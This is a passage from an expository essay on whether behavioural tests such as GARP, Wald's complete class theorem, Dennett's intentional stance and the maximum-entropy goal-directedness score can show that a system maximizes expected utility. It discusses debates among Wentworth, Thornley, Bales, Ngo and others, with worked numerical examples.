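A high score means little if the shopper had no chance to fail. If prices had stayed the same in week 2 while the budget doubled, the shopper could not have violated the axiom, however they spent the money. Economists therefore compare real shoppers with imaginary ones who choose at random among baskets that cost exactly their budget, an idea that *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces to Gary Becker in 1962. The same caution applies to machines. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reports that when researchers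 gave GPT-3.5 budgets to spend in 2023, its average index was above 0.997, higher than for people in comparable experiments. But those tests had only two goods and relatively few budgets.

Afriat's theorem is about utility without uncertainty. In 2015, Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published a test for expected utility in which the goods are payments that depend on an uncertain event. Suppose a customer spends $16 on a day when each dollar payable if it rains costs 60 cents and each dollar payable if it stays dry costs 40 cents. They buy $20 for rain and $10 for dry weather. On another day, the two prices are swapped and the customer has only $5.60. They buy $5 for rain and $6 for dry weather.

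These purchases satisfy GARP, because on the second day the customer couldn't afford the first day's choice. But if an extra dollar is never worth more to the customer when they have more money, the first purchase makes sense only if they think the chance of rain is at least 60 per cent, and the second only if they think it is at most 40 per cent, so no single belief fits both. Andrews found no published test of this kind on a language model.

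### Describing the outcomes more finely

These tests all depend on when two outcomes count as the same. If we treat a carrot that replaced a cookie as different from a carrot that replaced a pizza, the food machine has nine possible outcomes instead of three, and all 27 policies are optimal again. The observer still considers only outcomes, but the descriptions of those outcomes now include the machine's moves.

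The philosopher John Broome raised this problem for people in 1991, using an example that Filipović retells in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (2024). Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. His preferences are circular, yet they seem reasonable. The obvious solution is to split staying at home into two outcomes, one cowardly and one not, which removes the circularity.

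This works for any circular preferences. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can always split A into "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C". Requiring preferences to be transitive then excludes nothing. Broome's answer was to treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice plausibly makes such a difference, but Filipović objects that other cases are much less clear. Suppose Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains at home, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To decide whether this feeling makes staying at home a different outcome, we first have to know whether it is rational for Maurice to care about it, which is what the principle was meant to settle.

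James Dreier suggested asking whether Maurice cares about the difference, for example whether he would prefer staying at home after turning down Rome to going mountaineering. Nobody could offer him this choice, but he could say what he thinks of it. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, replies with the case of Mauricette, who has the same circle of preferences for a different reason. Going to Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her preferences seem just as reasonable as Maurice's, but nothing in her story suggests that she would give the answer Dreier requires. Mamou thinks that decision theory starts from a given description of everything relevant to the agent and can't be used to judge whether that description is legitimate. Filipović would give up the finer descriptions and accept that transitivity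 is required only in some kinds of decision.

These answers don't transfer easily to a thermostat or a bacterium, because neither can explain what it cares about and there is no obvious standard for what it would be rational for either to care about. The observer has to stipulate the outcomes. Andrews does this for language models by treating a reworded choice problem as the same problem, so a model that answers two wordings differently has violated the axioms. This seems fair, as long as the observer makes the stipulation before seeing the answers. But any verdict on whether a bacterium maximizes food is then relative to the stated list of outcomes, and a different list could change it.

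A similar argument came up in the discussion of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. One reader assumed that the theorem applies only once we pick out some interesting set of resources. Wentworth replied that it needs no notion of resources, only a notion of space and time to define what counts as far away. The reader answered that one can take any system, look at its effects on some distant region, and then describe that region in a way that makes those effects the system's goal. This answer has some merit, because the theorem also needs a fixed list of states. Steve Byrnes, another participant, pointed out that the theorem rules out no behavior if the system always starts in the same state and no two paths lead to the same later state. Each final state can then be reached by only one path, so whichever state the system ends up in could have been its goal. Wentworth agreed that this was "technically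 correct".

Richard Ngo argues in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) that the real world never returns to quite the same state if we describe it in full. A traveller who makes a round trip comes back slightly older, perhaps sunburnt, and with new memories. Leaving out such details restores the test, but requires a human judgement about which features matter. Byrnes was less worried. In principle, one could redescribe a wish never to use one's little finger as an absurdly complicated wish about the speeds of air molecules in 2050, but Byrnes regarded this as an irrelevant technicality because, as far as anyone can measure, there are many ways to reach the same endpoint.

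Ngo also objects that limiting utility to states rules out some ordinary goals. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world in the last year might not show whether they succeeded, since records can disappear or be false. The observer could add a reliable tally of past readers to the state, but including the complete history would mean that two different paths could never lead to the same state. The outcomes have to include enough of the past to express the goal, but not so much that every policy passes the test. Ngo thought it better to give up on using formal coherence to predict behaviour.

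### When the system can't see the state

The proof of the toy theorem also assumes that the system observes the whole state. If the food machine chooses between closed boxes, misleading labels may cause it to take the pizza on one occasion and the carrot on another, so these choices don't show which food it prefers. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that moving from an MDP to a POMDP "completely destroys the proof", since it no longer makes sense to assign values to the earlier states. In a POMDP, what the system can achieve depends on what it knows, and it may act partly to leave itself information for later.

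Counting what the system knows as part of the state brings back the difficulty about paths that never meet. Ngo gives the example of an agent that goes from a good state to a bad one and back to learn something. This looks incoherent if the state leaves out the agent's memory. Including memory means that the agent never returns to its starting state, but that excuses a pointless round trip just as easily. To tell a useful trip from a pointless one, the observer has to say what the agent believed before it left and what it could have expected to learn. The theorem would then have to yield a probability distribution as well as a utility function, which Wentworth and Lorell leave as an open problem.

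## Pareto optimality as a test

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, from the 1940s, supplies the probability distribution that the toy theorem about final states lacks. It starts from a list of possible worlds and a score for each available policy in each world. The corresponding test uses a list of the worlds or resources that matter. A system fails if its policy is dominated, meaning that another available policy does at least as well on every item and better on at least one. Otherwise the policy is Pareto optimal, and in many cases Wald's theorem then guarantees that it maximizes expected utility for some set of beliefs.

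### Three policies and a coin

Suppose a system is in one of two possible worlds and doesn't know which. It has three policies to choose from.

| Policy | Payoff in world 1 | Payoff in world 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

Neither A nor B dominates C, because each does worse than C in one of the worlds. But a system that tosses a fair coin to decide between A and B gets 5 on average in either world, so this mixture dominates C. No belief about the worlds makes C the best choice. If the probability of world 1 is p, A has an expected payoff of 10p and B has 10(1 − p). The larger of these is always at least 5, while C always gets 4.

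Suppose the system can also choose a policy D, which pays 7 in world 1 and 6 in world 2, for an expected payoff of 6 + p. D is at least as good as A when p is at most 2/3 and at least as good as B when p is at least 4/11, so it is optimal for any p in that range. An observer who sees the system choose D can conclude that, if it is a maximizer with these payoffs, it gives world 1 a probability between about 36 and 67 per cent.

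### Why an undominated policy has weights

For the general argument, we can plot each policy as a point, with its payoff in world 1 on the horizontal axis and its payoff in world 2 on the vertical axis. Mixing policies fills in the straight lines between the points and the area they enclose. This makes the set convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

Pick any undominated point in this set. Points that do better in both worlds lie above it and to its right, and none of them is achievable. That region is also convex, and a straight line can always separate two convex regions that don't overlap. The line passes through the chosen point and has an equation of the form

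w₁ × (payoff in world 1) + w₂ × (payoff in world 2) = constant.

Every achievable point lies on the line or on the side away from the better points, so the chosen policy has the highest weighted sum available. Neither weight can be negative, because a large enough gain in the world with the negative weight would put a better point on the wrong side of the line. Dividing both weights by their total makes them add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. With more than two worlds, a supporting hyperplane (a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent) replaces the line.

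For policy D, the line can tilt until it lies along one of the two edges that meet at D. Moving from A to D gives up 3 in world 1 for 6 in world 2, which breaks even when p is 2/3. Moving from D to B gives up 7 in world 1 for 4 in world 2, which breaks even when p is 4/11.

Rougier (2015), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, states the theorem for finite numbers of actions and worlds. A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected payoff for some probabilities that give every world a positive chance. A policy that maximizes expected payoff for such probabilities must be undominated, since any policy that did at least as well in every world and better in some would have a higher expected payoff. The positive chances are necessary because a system that was certain of world 1 would have the same expected payoff whether it got 0 or −50 in world 2. Versions for infinite sets need technical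 conditions.

The theorem also covers policies that respond to observations. With the original umbrella utilities, the walkers' plans have these average payoffs:

| Plan | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 5 | 5 |
| Never take it | 0 | 10 |
| Take it when the barometer falls | 4 | 8.5 |
| Take it when the barometer rises | 1 | 6.5 |

The walker who reads the barometer backwards does worse than the sensible walker in both kinds of weather, and so fails the test. Earlier, an observer could excuse this walker by changing the utilities or the beliefs about barometers, but the test fixes both in advance. The observer can still choose the chance of rain before anyone looks at the barometer, but no value makes the backward plan optimal. The sensible plan is optimal when that chance is between 3/11 and 7/9. Rougier also proves that one can find the best complete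 plan by revising the probabilities after each observation and then choosing the best act. A system with an undominated policy therefore behaves as though it were updating its beliefs by Bayes's rule.

However, Wald's theorem doesn't derive all of expected utility theory from dominance. The observer can get probabilities from the theorem but has to supply the utilities, because the theorem relies on averaging over chance events within each world, such as coin tosses and barometer errors. Suppose the payoffs of A, B and C are units of food, and the system's utility is the square root of the amount it eats. C then has a utility of 2 in both worlds, while tossing a coin between A and B has an expected utility of about 1.6. C is now undominated, and it is optimal if the two worlds are equally likely.

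### Several goals instead of several worlds

The axes can also stand for the utilities of different people. *Complete Class* uses the same reasoning to derive a variant of a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about acting on behalf of a group. As *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) summarizes Harsanyi's result, if the people an agent serves have the same beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

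Fixed weights are not enough if the people disagree about the facts. Suppose a machine has one pizza for Ann and Ben tomorrow. Ann thinks the chance of rain is 90 per cent, and Ben thinks it is 10 per cent. If the machine's policy is to divide the pizza equally, each expects half. If its policy is to give the whole pizza to Ann if it rains and to Ben if it doesn't, each expects nine tenths, so both prefer the second policy. Critch and Russell show that, in general, the weights have to shift towards whoever's beliefs fit the observations better. Someone who watched only the deliveries might think the machine's goals changed with the weather, although its policy is Pareto optimal when each person judges it by their own beliefs.

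### Prices and Wentworth's measuring stick

When the listed items are resources, the weights set the rate at which one can be traded for another. Suppose a delivery robot has limited time and battery charge. At one junction it accepts a 4-minute delay to save 1 unit of charge, and at another it uses 3 extra units to save 3 minutes. The first choice makes sense only if a unit of charge is worth at least 4 minutes, and the second only if it is worth at most 1 minute. If the robot had done the opposite at both junctions, it would have finished a minute earlier with 2 more units of charge. This comparison doesn't require coin tosses, because savings at different junctions add up.

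Wentworth calls a resource like this a "measuring stick of utility". Amounts of it add up across decisions, and having more is better if everything else is equal. Money usually has both properties. Suppose someone pays a dollar to swap an apple for an orange, then another dollar to swap back. If they maximize a utility function over fruit and money, the first swap means that an orange is at least as good as an apple and a dollar, and the second means that an apple is at least as good as an orange and a dollar. Together, these imply that they are no worse off with the same apple and two dollars less, so either they have no such utility function or they don't value extra money.

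An observer could still rationalize this round trip, like the traveller's to Paris, with a utility function over the history of swaps. The person might also have learned something between swaps. For example, it may be worth paying to try an orange and swapping it back only if it is sour. The comparison therefore has to cover all possible worlds, as Wentworth's does.

The amounts have to add up, but equal amounts needn't be equally valuable. The tenth dollar may matter less than the first, and the argument about the apple still works as long as the tenth dollar matters a little.

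Wentworth's test uses resources such as money and energy because they are useful for a very wide range of goals. A system that wastes them will probably be bad at steering the world towards any particular result. He admits that the argument is intuitive and that he doesn't know how to recognize a resource in an unfamiliar setting, such as a simulated world with strange physics. One reader added that a resource helps a system only if the system controls it, since fuel controlled by an enemy makes things worse for the system.

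### Thornley and incomplete preferences

The first step of the argument that Shah had attacked is that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will pursue dominated strategies. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected to this step, finding that none of the theorems AI safety researchers had cited for it establishes it. Dominated strategies don't appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem or in Savage's. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that together are certain to lose money, but this restricts only beliefs. Wald's theorem is about dominance, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

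Thornley's main objection is to completeness. On his account, someone can lack a preference between two things without being indifferent between them. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose it. If they still have no preference after the dollar is added, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. So always choosing something doesn't show that their preferences are complete.

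The standard argument against such gaps is a money pump. The person is willing to swap the egg for the album, because they don't prefer the egg. They are then willing to swap the album for the same egg with a scratch on it, because they don't prefer the album to that either. The two swaps leave them with a worse egg than they started with.

Thornley replies that they can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down, so after giving up the egg, they keep the album. He also argues that this rule never requires them to act against a preference, as long as they know which trades are coming, can plan ahead and have transitive strict preferences. Suppose the rule forbids the scratched egg and leaves only a third item. Taking that item would go against a preference only if they liked it less than the scratched egg. But then both items would be worse than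 the original egg, and someone who planned ahead would have kept the original.

A critic in the discussion replied that every theorem has assumptions and nobody expects a short description to list them all. The critic offered a simple theorem about an agent that names a price for moving from any situation to any other. If no round trip costs it money overall, and it would pay to go from X to Y and from Y to Z, then it must demand payment to go from Z to X. Thornley accepted the theorem but said it rules out only cycles of preference, which falls far short of showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. The critic acknowledged that the theorem assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every move. By the end they largely agreed about the mathematics. If an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, Wald's theorem links undominated choice to expected utility. They still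 disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

The rule makes choices depend on history. Someone who has turned down the egg will refuse the scratched egg and keep the album, while someone who has only ever owned the album may accept the scratched egg. If a scratch makes an egg worse, no utility function over final possessions fits both swapping the album for the scratched egg and swapping the egg for the album. The owner passes a test for waste applied to each situation separately but fails a test for maximizing utility over possessions.

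A defender of completeness could reply with a case in which the owner doesn't yet know whether they will start with the egg and be offered the album, or start with the album and be offered the scratched egg. The two are equally likely. If the owner always swaps, they have an even chance of ending up with the album or the scratched egg. If they never swap, they have an even chance of the album or the undamaged egg, which is clearly better. Thornley's rule doesn't prevent this loss, because an owner who is offered the scratched egg started with the album and never turned down the undamaged egg. But the reply applies only to an agent that chooses a policy before learning its situation and cares only about the chance of each final possession. Those assumptions suit a designer better than an owner who already has the album.

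### A game that nobody should refuse

*Let's look for coherence theorems* examines whether the claim Thornley criticized holds in general. It considers single-player games with a hidden state and possibly infinitely many turns. Some outcomes are better than others, but the player may be unable to compare some pairs. The conjecture is that any policy that doesn't maximize expected utility is dominated by another.

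The essay's counterexample is a game about a hidden whole number. The player can refuse to play, which leaves things as they are, or name a number, which wins unless it is the hidden one. Refusing is undominated, because every number loses in some world. Yet refusing doesn't maximize expected utility, whatever probabilities are assigned to the possible numbers. If losing is a million times as bad as winning is good, naming a number is better than refusing when that number's probability is below one in 1,000,001. Such a number always exists, because infinitely many probabilities that add up to 1 must include arbitrarily small ones.

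The counterexample requires infinitely many possible numbers. If the hidden number is between 1 and 100 and all are equally likely, refusing is optimal when losing is at least 99 times as bad as winning is good. The essay notes that the conjecture holds for one-turn games, by Wald's theorem, and leaves open whether it holds when the number of turns has a fixed limit.

The counterexample also depends on excluding random choices. A player who picks a number at random from the first two million has at most a one-in-two-million chance of losing in any world. If losses are a million times as large as gains, this player's expected utility is positive in every world, so refusing is dominated. This works for any fixed utilities, though the range of numbers must be larger if losing is worse. The counterexample works only because the essay doesn't specify how bad losing is, and no single range is large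 enough for every possibility. It is a good objection to deriving utilities from dominance, but a weaker one to a test that fixes the utilities first.

One commenter thought the definition of dominance was too strict, since a player who refuses every bet that could lose is passing up free money. The essay's author replied that ruling this out would be hard without assuming the probabilities that the theorem was supposed to derive.

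### Does exploitation matter in practice?

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines the argument that advanced AI will maximize expected utility because otherwise it could be led through a series of trades to a guaranteed loss. He suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model a system's behaviour. But he finds no such argument for continuity, another of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid a chance a billion times smaller. This may be foolish, but the agent isn't certain to lose anything it values more than the safety it buys. An observer with a finite list of policies couldn't detect the violation, since an expected utility maximizer that put a very large weight on avoiding the outcome would make the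 same choice.

Bales also doubts that capable systems will avoid exploitation altogether. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Alice and Bob may outvote Carol to choose X over Y, Bob and Carol outvote Alice to choose Y over Z, and Carol and Alice outvote Bob to choose Z over X. Boards presumably keep voting this way because nobody exploits the circular preferences, or because voting has other advantages.

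An exploitable system loses nothing if it never meets an exploiter. An exploiter must also know the system's preferences and control something the system wants. Even then, the exploiter could often gain more by lying to the system or threatening it, and a perfect expected utility maximizer has no special protection against lies. Removing every inconsistency takes effort that could go into something more useful, such as understanding the stock market, and exact maximization can require an impractical amount of computation. Bales concludes that the pressure to avoid exploitation may push AI systems towards approximate maximization, especially in situations they often meet.

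These are reasons to doubt that capable systems will pass a strict Pareto test, but they don't justify rejecting the test as a criterion. If every capable system were bound to pass, we would learn very little about a system from its passing. They do suggest measuring how much a system wastes instead of failing it for a single bad trade.

### How the test becomes trivial again

When policies are compared in many respects, almost all of them are Pareto optimal. Suppose 100 policies have random, unrelated scores in each respect. With two respects, on average about five policies are undominated by any other single policy, and with three, about 14 are. With 20, the chance that a particular policy dominates another is less than one in a million, so usually all 100 are undominated. Allowing mixtures of policies excludes more of them, but the number left still rises as respects are added.

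A commenter on *Let's look for coherence theorems* describes a system that gathers energy in one region of the universe. If the observer treats energy at different times as incomparable, the system may escape domination by doing well at a single moment and neglecting the rest. The commenter suggests that undominated policies will come close to maximizing expected utility only if the preferences are simple compared with the world. This seems plausible, but nobody in the discussion proved it or settled how to measure simplicity. In the extreme case, an observer who counts the system's own twitches as one of the respects in which outcomes are compared is repeating Shah's construction.

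Adding possible worlds has a similar effect. Bales says that even if we restrict the utilities, expected utility theory remains uninformative if we can attribute any probabilities we like. This is right if the observer can add worlds freely, but too strong if the worlds and their payoffs are fixed, since no probability then makes policy C optimal. For example, the walker who reads the barometer backwards has an undominated plan once we add worlds where barometers rise before rain. The environment in which McGregor and colleagues reward a system for following its own policy is an extreme case of an added world.

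As with the rock, the verdict also depends on which policies were available, and even experts can overlook one. Statisticians had long estimated several averages at once by using each sample average as its own estimate. Charles Stein then showed that, when there are at least three averages and the errors are normally distributed, another method has a lower expected total squared error whatever the true values are. Rougier notes that methods related to the older one still prevail in applied statistics. He also points out that someone can know that their rule is dominated without knowing which rule dominates it. An undominated policy needn't be the one that dominates it. In the first example, A is undominated but doesn't dominate C.

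Passing the test also reveals little about how a system chooses. Suppose a system multiplies its payoffs in the two worlds and picks the policy, mixed or not, with the largest product. Offered A, B and D, it picks D, as an expected utility maximizer might. Offered a choice between (20, 0) and (0, 5), it tosses a fair coin, which gives it (10, 2.5) on average. That is optimal only if the probability of world 1 is 1/5, which is outside the range that made D optimal. Each choice is undominated by itself, but no single probability makes both optimal. If the payoffs from the two choices add up, the system gets 17 in world 1 and 8.5 in world 2. A different pair of mixtures would give it 19.25 and 8.5, so the system fails the test when both choices are tested together.

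Even when one set of weights fits everything a system does, the weights don't separate its beliefs from its utilities, any more than a single choice about an umbrella does. A system with equal weights on two worlds may think them equally likely, or may give world 1 a probability of 1/5 but care four times as much about each unit of payoff there. Its response to evidence doesn't distinguish these cases either, because a falling barometer raises the weight on rain relative to dry weather by a factor of 8/3 whether the original weight came from a belief that rain was likely or from a strong dislike of getting wet. To find out what the system believes, the observer has to first fix the size of the payoffs in each world, or find evidence of the belief outside the system's choices.

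## The intentional stance: does treating the system as an agent predict it better?

Choices alone don't separate a system's beliefs from its utilities, so an observer needs another way to decide which beliefs and utilities to attribute to it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposes working out what the system ought to believe and want in its situation, predicting that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires, and checking whether it does. If this strategy predicts the system's behavior reliably and in detail, Dennett holds that the system really does have beliefs and desires.

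### Predicting a chess computer

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) imagines a player trying to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, the player applies the laws of nature to the machine's physical state. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables to track. From the design stance, the player studies the program and assumes that every part does its job. This works unless the machine breaks down. From the intentional stance, the player asks which move would be most rational for something that wants to win and knows the position.

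Dennett thought the best chess programs of the time were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so in practice only the intentional stance worked. He used "rational" to mean optimal for a weighted set of goals, given the machine's information. This is close to maximizing expected utility. He didn't mind whether anyone called the machine's information "beliefs", because the predictions would be the same.

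Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, adds rules for choosing the beliefs and desires. The observer should credit a system with believing the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. The observer should also credit it with the desires it ought to have, which for people start with things like survival, food and comfort. Attributing a false belief requires explaining where it came from, such as a trick of the light that made someone seem to see a snake on a barstool. These rules remove some of the freedom that made the triviality objection easy to state. An observer who says the walker reads the barometer backwards because of a false belief about barometers must now also explain how the walker got that belief.

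Dennett then asks whether his definition excludes anything. Someone could say that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put. Dennett disqualifies the lectern because we already knew that it would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. But he allows that the strategy works "at least a little bit" for lightning, which an electrician once told him always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second best. He also thinks that thermostats differ from people only in degree.

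### The Martian who needs only physics

If the intentional stance matters only because the alternatives are too hard for us, whether something has beliefs may seem to depend on who is observing it. Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians who could predict every human movement from the motions of particles. They would no more need to attribute beliefs and desires to us than an engineer needs to attribute them to a thermostat, so from their point of view, it seems, we wouldn't be believers at all.

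Dennett replies that these Martians would be missing a real pattern. They could predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, but they wouldn't see what those movements have in common with the countless others, by other people, that would have had the same effect on the market.

He also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling. They watch Mrs Gardner answer the phone and hear that the caller is bringing the boss home to dinner within the hour. She asks the caller to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon arrive carrying two people and a bottle. To make the same prediction, the Martian has to calculate a huge number of physical interactions, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles away. To the Martian, who lacks the intentional stance, the Earthling's success would look like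 magic.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) makes a similar point about John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. A computer built out of these cells can play chess. Anyone who applies the rule can predict the grid perfectly, but they have to calculate trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who realizes that the grid is playing chess can work out its likely next move in their head. They will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break it.

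The intentional stance therefore doesn't have to be more accurate than physics. Dennett says that physical predictions trump design predictions, which trump intentional ones, but that the more accurate methods usually take too much work to use. In the same essay he says that a pattern in some data is real if there is a more efficient description of the data than listing every item. This seems a good answer to Nozick, because the fact that such a short description predicts the stockbrokers so well is a fact about them, not about our ignorance. Dennett's criterion still leaves open how good the predictions have to be and what to compare them with.

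### Scoring a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness. In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right. Suppose it moves toward the cheese with probability 0.8.

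The observer first proposes a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A perfect maximizer would always get the cheese, but the measure must also work for agents that make mistakes. It therefore uses the most random policy that reaches each possible level of expected utility, from −1 to 1. For example, a mouse can average 0.6 by heading for the cheese 80 per cent of the time whichever side it is on, or by always doing so when the cheese is on the right and 60 per cent of the time when it is on the left. The measure uses the first policy because it is more random, and so adds no assumptions about the mouse beyond its expected utility.

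For a single decision, the most random policies give each move a probability proportional to e raised to the power of β times the move's expected utility, where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. If β is 0, the mouse chooses each move with equal probability, and as β grows, it gets closer to pursuing the goal perfectly. If β is ln 2, the exponential is 2 for moving towards the cheese and ½ for moving away, so the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. For a series of choices in an MDP, the calculation works backwards from the last step.

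The observer then picks whichever of these policies best predicts the mouse and compares it with random guessing. The quality of a prediction is the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did:

- Predicting with the 0.8 policy: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50
- Guessing at random: ln 0.5 = −0.69

The difference is 0.19 nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69 nats, because the best prediction then assigns probability 1 to the mouse's move, so its average logarithm is 0.

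MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. This evidence adds up over time. If the mouse heads for the cheese on 80 of 100 occasions, that record is more than 200 million times as probable under the 0.8 policy as under coin tossing.

### Three proofs and an oddity

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score stays the same if the observer adds a constant to the utility function or multiplies it by any number except 0. They also prove that the score ranges from 0, for random choice, to the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each decision, for a policy that is the only optimal one. A system also scores 0 for any utility it can't affect, so a mouse scores 0 for the goal of making the sun rise.

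The first result also covers negative numbers, so a system that minimizes a utility function scores as high as one that maximizes it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69. With the first set of umbrella utilities, the walker who reads the barometer backwards also scores 0.69, because that plan has the lowest expected utility of the four deterministic plans.

MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely a policy's performance is to be an accident. That fits the walker quite well, since getting the worst possible result probably takes a mistaken belief about barometers and not just carelessness. But it would be strange to say that the walker maximizes the umbrella utilities. They suggest that one could make the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance. This works if the observer has settled on a utility function, but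 an observer who may choose any utility over getting the cheese can reverse the sign and say that the mouse wants to avoid the cheese.

When the goal is unknown, the measure takes the highest score over a class of utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small simulated world with a cliff, a goal area and a wind that sometimes blows the agent off course. They computed optimal policies for goal areas of different sizes. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 16.8 with three, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of trying (with four squares, it rose slightly to 18.9). When an algorithm searched for a utility function instead, the average score stayed between 32 and 36. The policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted the agent's behavior better than the true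 reward did. The utility function with the highest score may therefore not be the one the policy was designed to maximize.

The score also depends on the pattern of mistakes the measure assumes. A policy that moved at random 10 per cent of the time scored only 2.4 for the true reward, compared with 26.1 when the algorithm could search for a better-fitting utility. This is probably because the measure assumes that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, whereas the random moves were just as likely beside the cliff as anywhere else.

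### How triviality returns

If the mouse's utility can depend on both where the cheese is and which way the mouse moves, Shah's construction gives each deterministic policy a utility function for which it is the only optimal policy. Every deterministic policy therefore gets the maximum score.

| What the mouse does | Score if utility depends only on getting the cheese | Score if utility may depend on the cheese's position and the mouse's move |
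|---|---|---|
| Always heads for the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Heads for it with probability 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Always goes right | 0 | 0.69 |
| Heads for it always on the right, 60 per cent of the time on the left | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 |

The score in the last column measures only how far the mouse's behaviour is from random, much like the uniqueness test of McGregor and colleagues. A mouse that always goes right is completely predictable, but the hypothesis that it wants cheese doesn't help predict its behaviour. Only the middle column distinguishes behaviour that is merely predictable from behaviour that this hypothesis helps predict.

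MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the problem and avoid it by letting the observer leave the system's actions out of the utility function. The observer must also exclude combinations of variables that reveal the actions. If utility can depend on both the mouse's final square and the cheese's position, together they reveal every move, and all deterministic policies get 0.69 again. MacDermott and colleagues also mention the option of penalizing complicated utility functions.

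The score depends heavily on the choice of variables. One of their theorems is that if a system can influence a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it scores at least as high for the nearer one. So an agent that is goal-directed towards next week's state must also be goal-directed towards tomorrow's. The observer therefore doesn't have to look far ahead, but also can't tell from the score whether the agent cares about next week's state for its own sake. Wentworth and Lorell, by contrast, asked about distant outcomes because short-range aims are so easy to fit. The score is trivial for the nearest outcomes, which are the system's own movements.

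The comparison with random guessing also leaves out part of Dennett's test. Dennett rejected the lectern because we could predict it perfectly well without mentioning beliefs, and the score doesn't measure this. If the lectern can either stay or leave at each moment, and its utility depends on where it is, then a lectern that always stays gets the maximum score. It gets 0 only if the observer decides that it had no other option. MacDermott and colleagues cite an earlier method by Laurent Orseau and others that is closer to Dennett's test, because it compares the hypothesis that a system is an agent with the hypothesis that it is "just a device".

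Dennett also wanted to predict behaviour nobody has seen yet, while the score measures how well a goal fits a policy the observer can already sample. In *Intentional Systems* he imagines a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar for food. If someone moves the bar an inch further away, a rule based on the mouse's past movements predicts that it will take four steps and poke its nose into empty air. Anyone who thinks the mouse wants food expects a fifth step. MacDermott and colleagues concede that their score covers only the situations a system normally meets. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them into different parts of the environment.

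### Cheese-craving stones

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such score can be an objective measure. They first imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every strategy there is equally good at getting cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese. A stone that can't move raises a similar difficulty, as does a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes.

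The formula handles these cases better than the objection suggests. If every policy gets the same expected utility, the most random one is to toss a coin, and the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest score any behaviour could get, so all behaviours are equally directed towards the cheese. It seems more natural to say that the situation provides no evidence either way. MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

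The examples show that the score doesn't distinguish having a goal from being able to reach it, since a hungry mouse gets 0 for searching a grid with no cheese. Tom Everitt, who co-wrote *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, later worked with other researchers to try to separate the two in language models. They first measured what a model can do, and then how much of that ability it uses.

The more serious objection is that the score can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same move in every situation the observer considers. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. It might want the cheese now, or want to claim it and eat it later. The observer can separate some of these goals by adding situations, such as replacing the cheese with another food, but there will always be a finer distinction that the new situations don't test. The score can still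 be useful, but a high score for "getting the cheese" applies equally to every goal that leads to the same moves in the situations tested.

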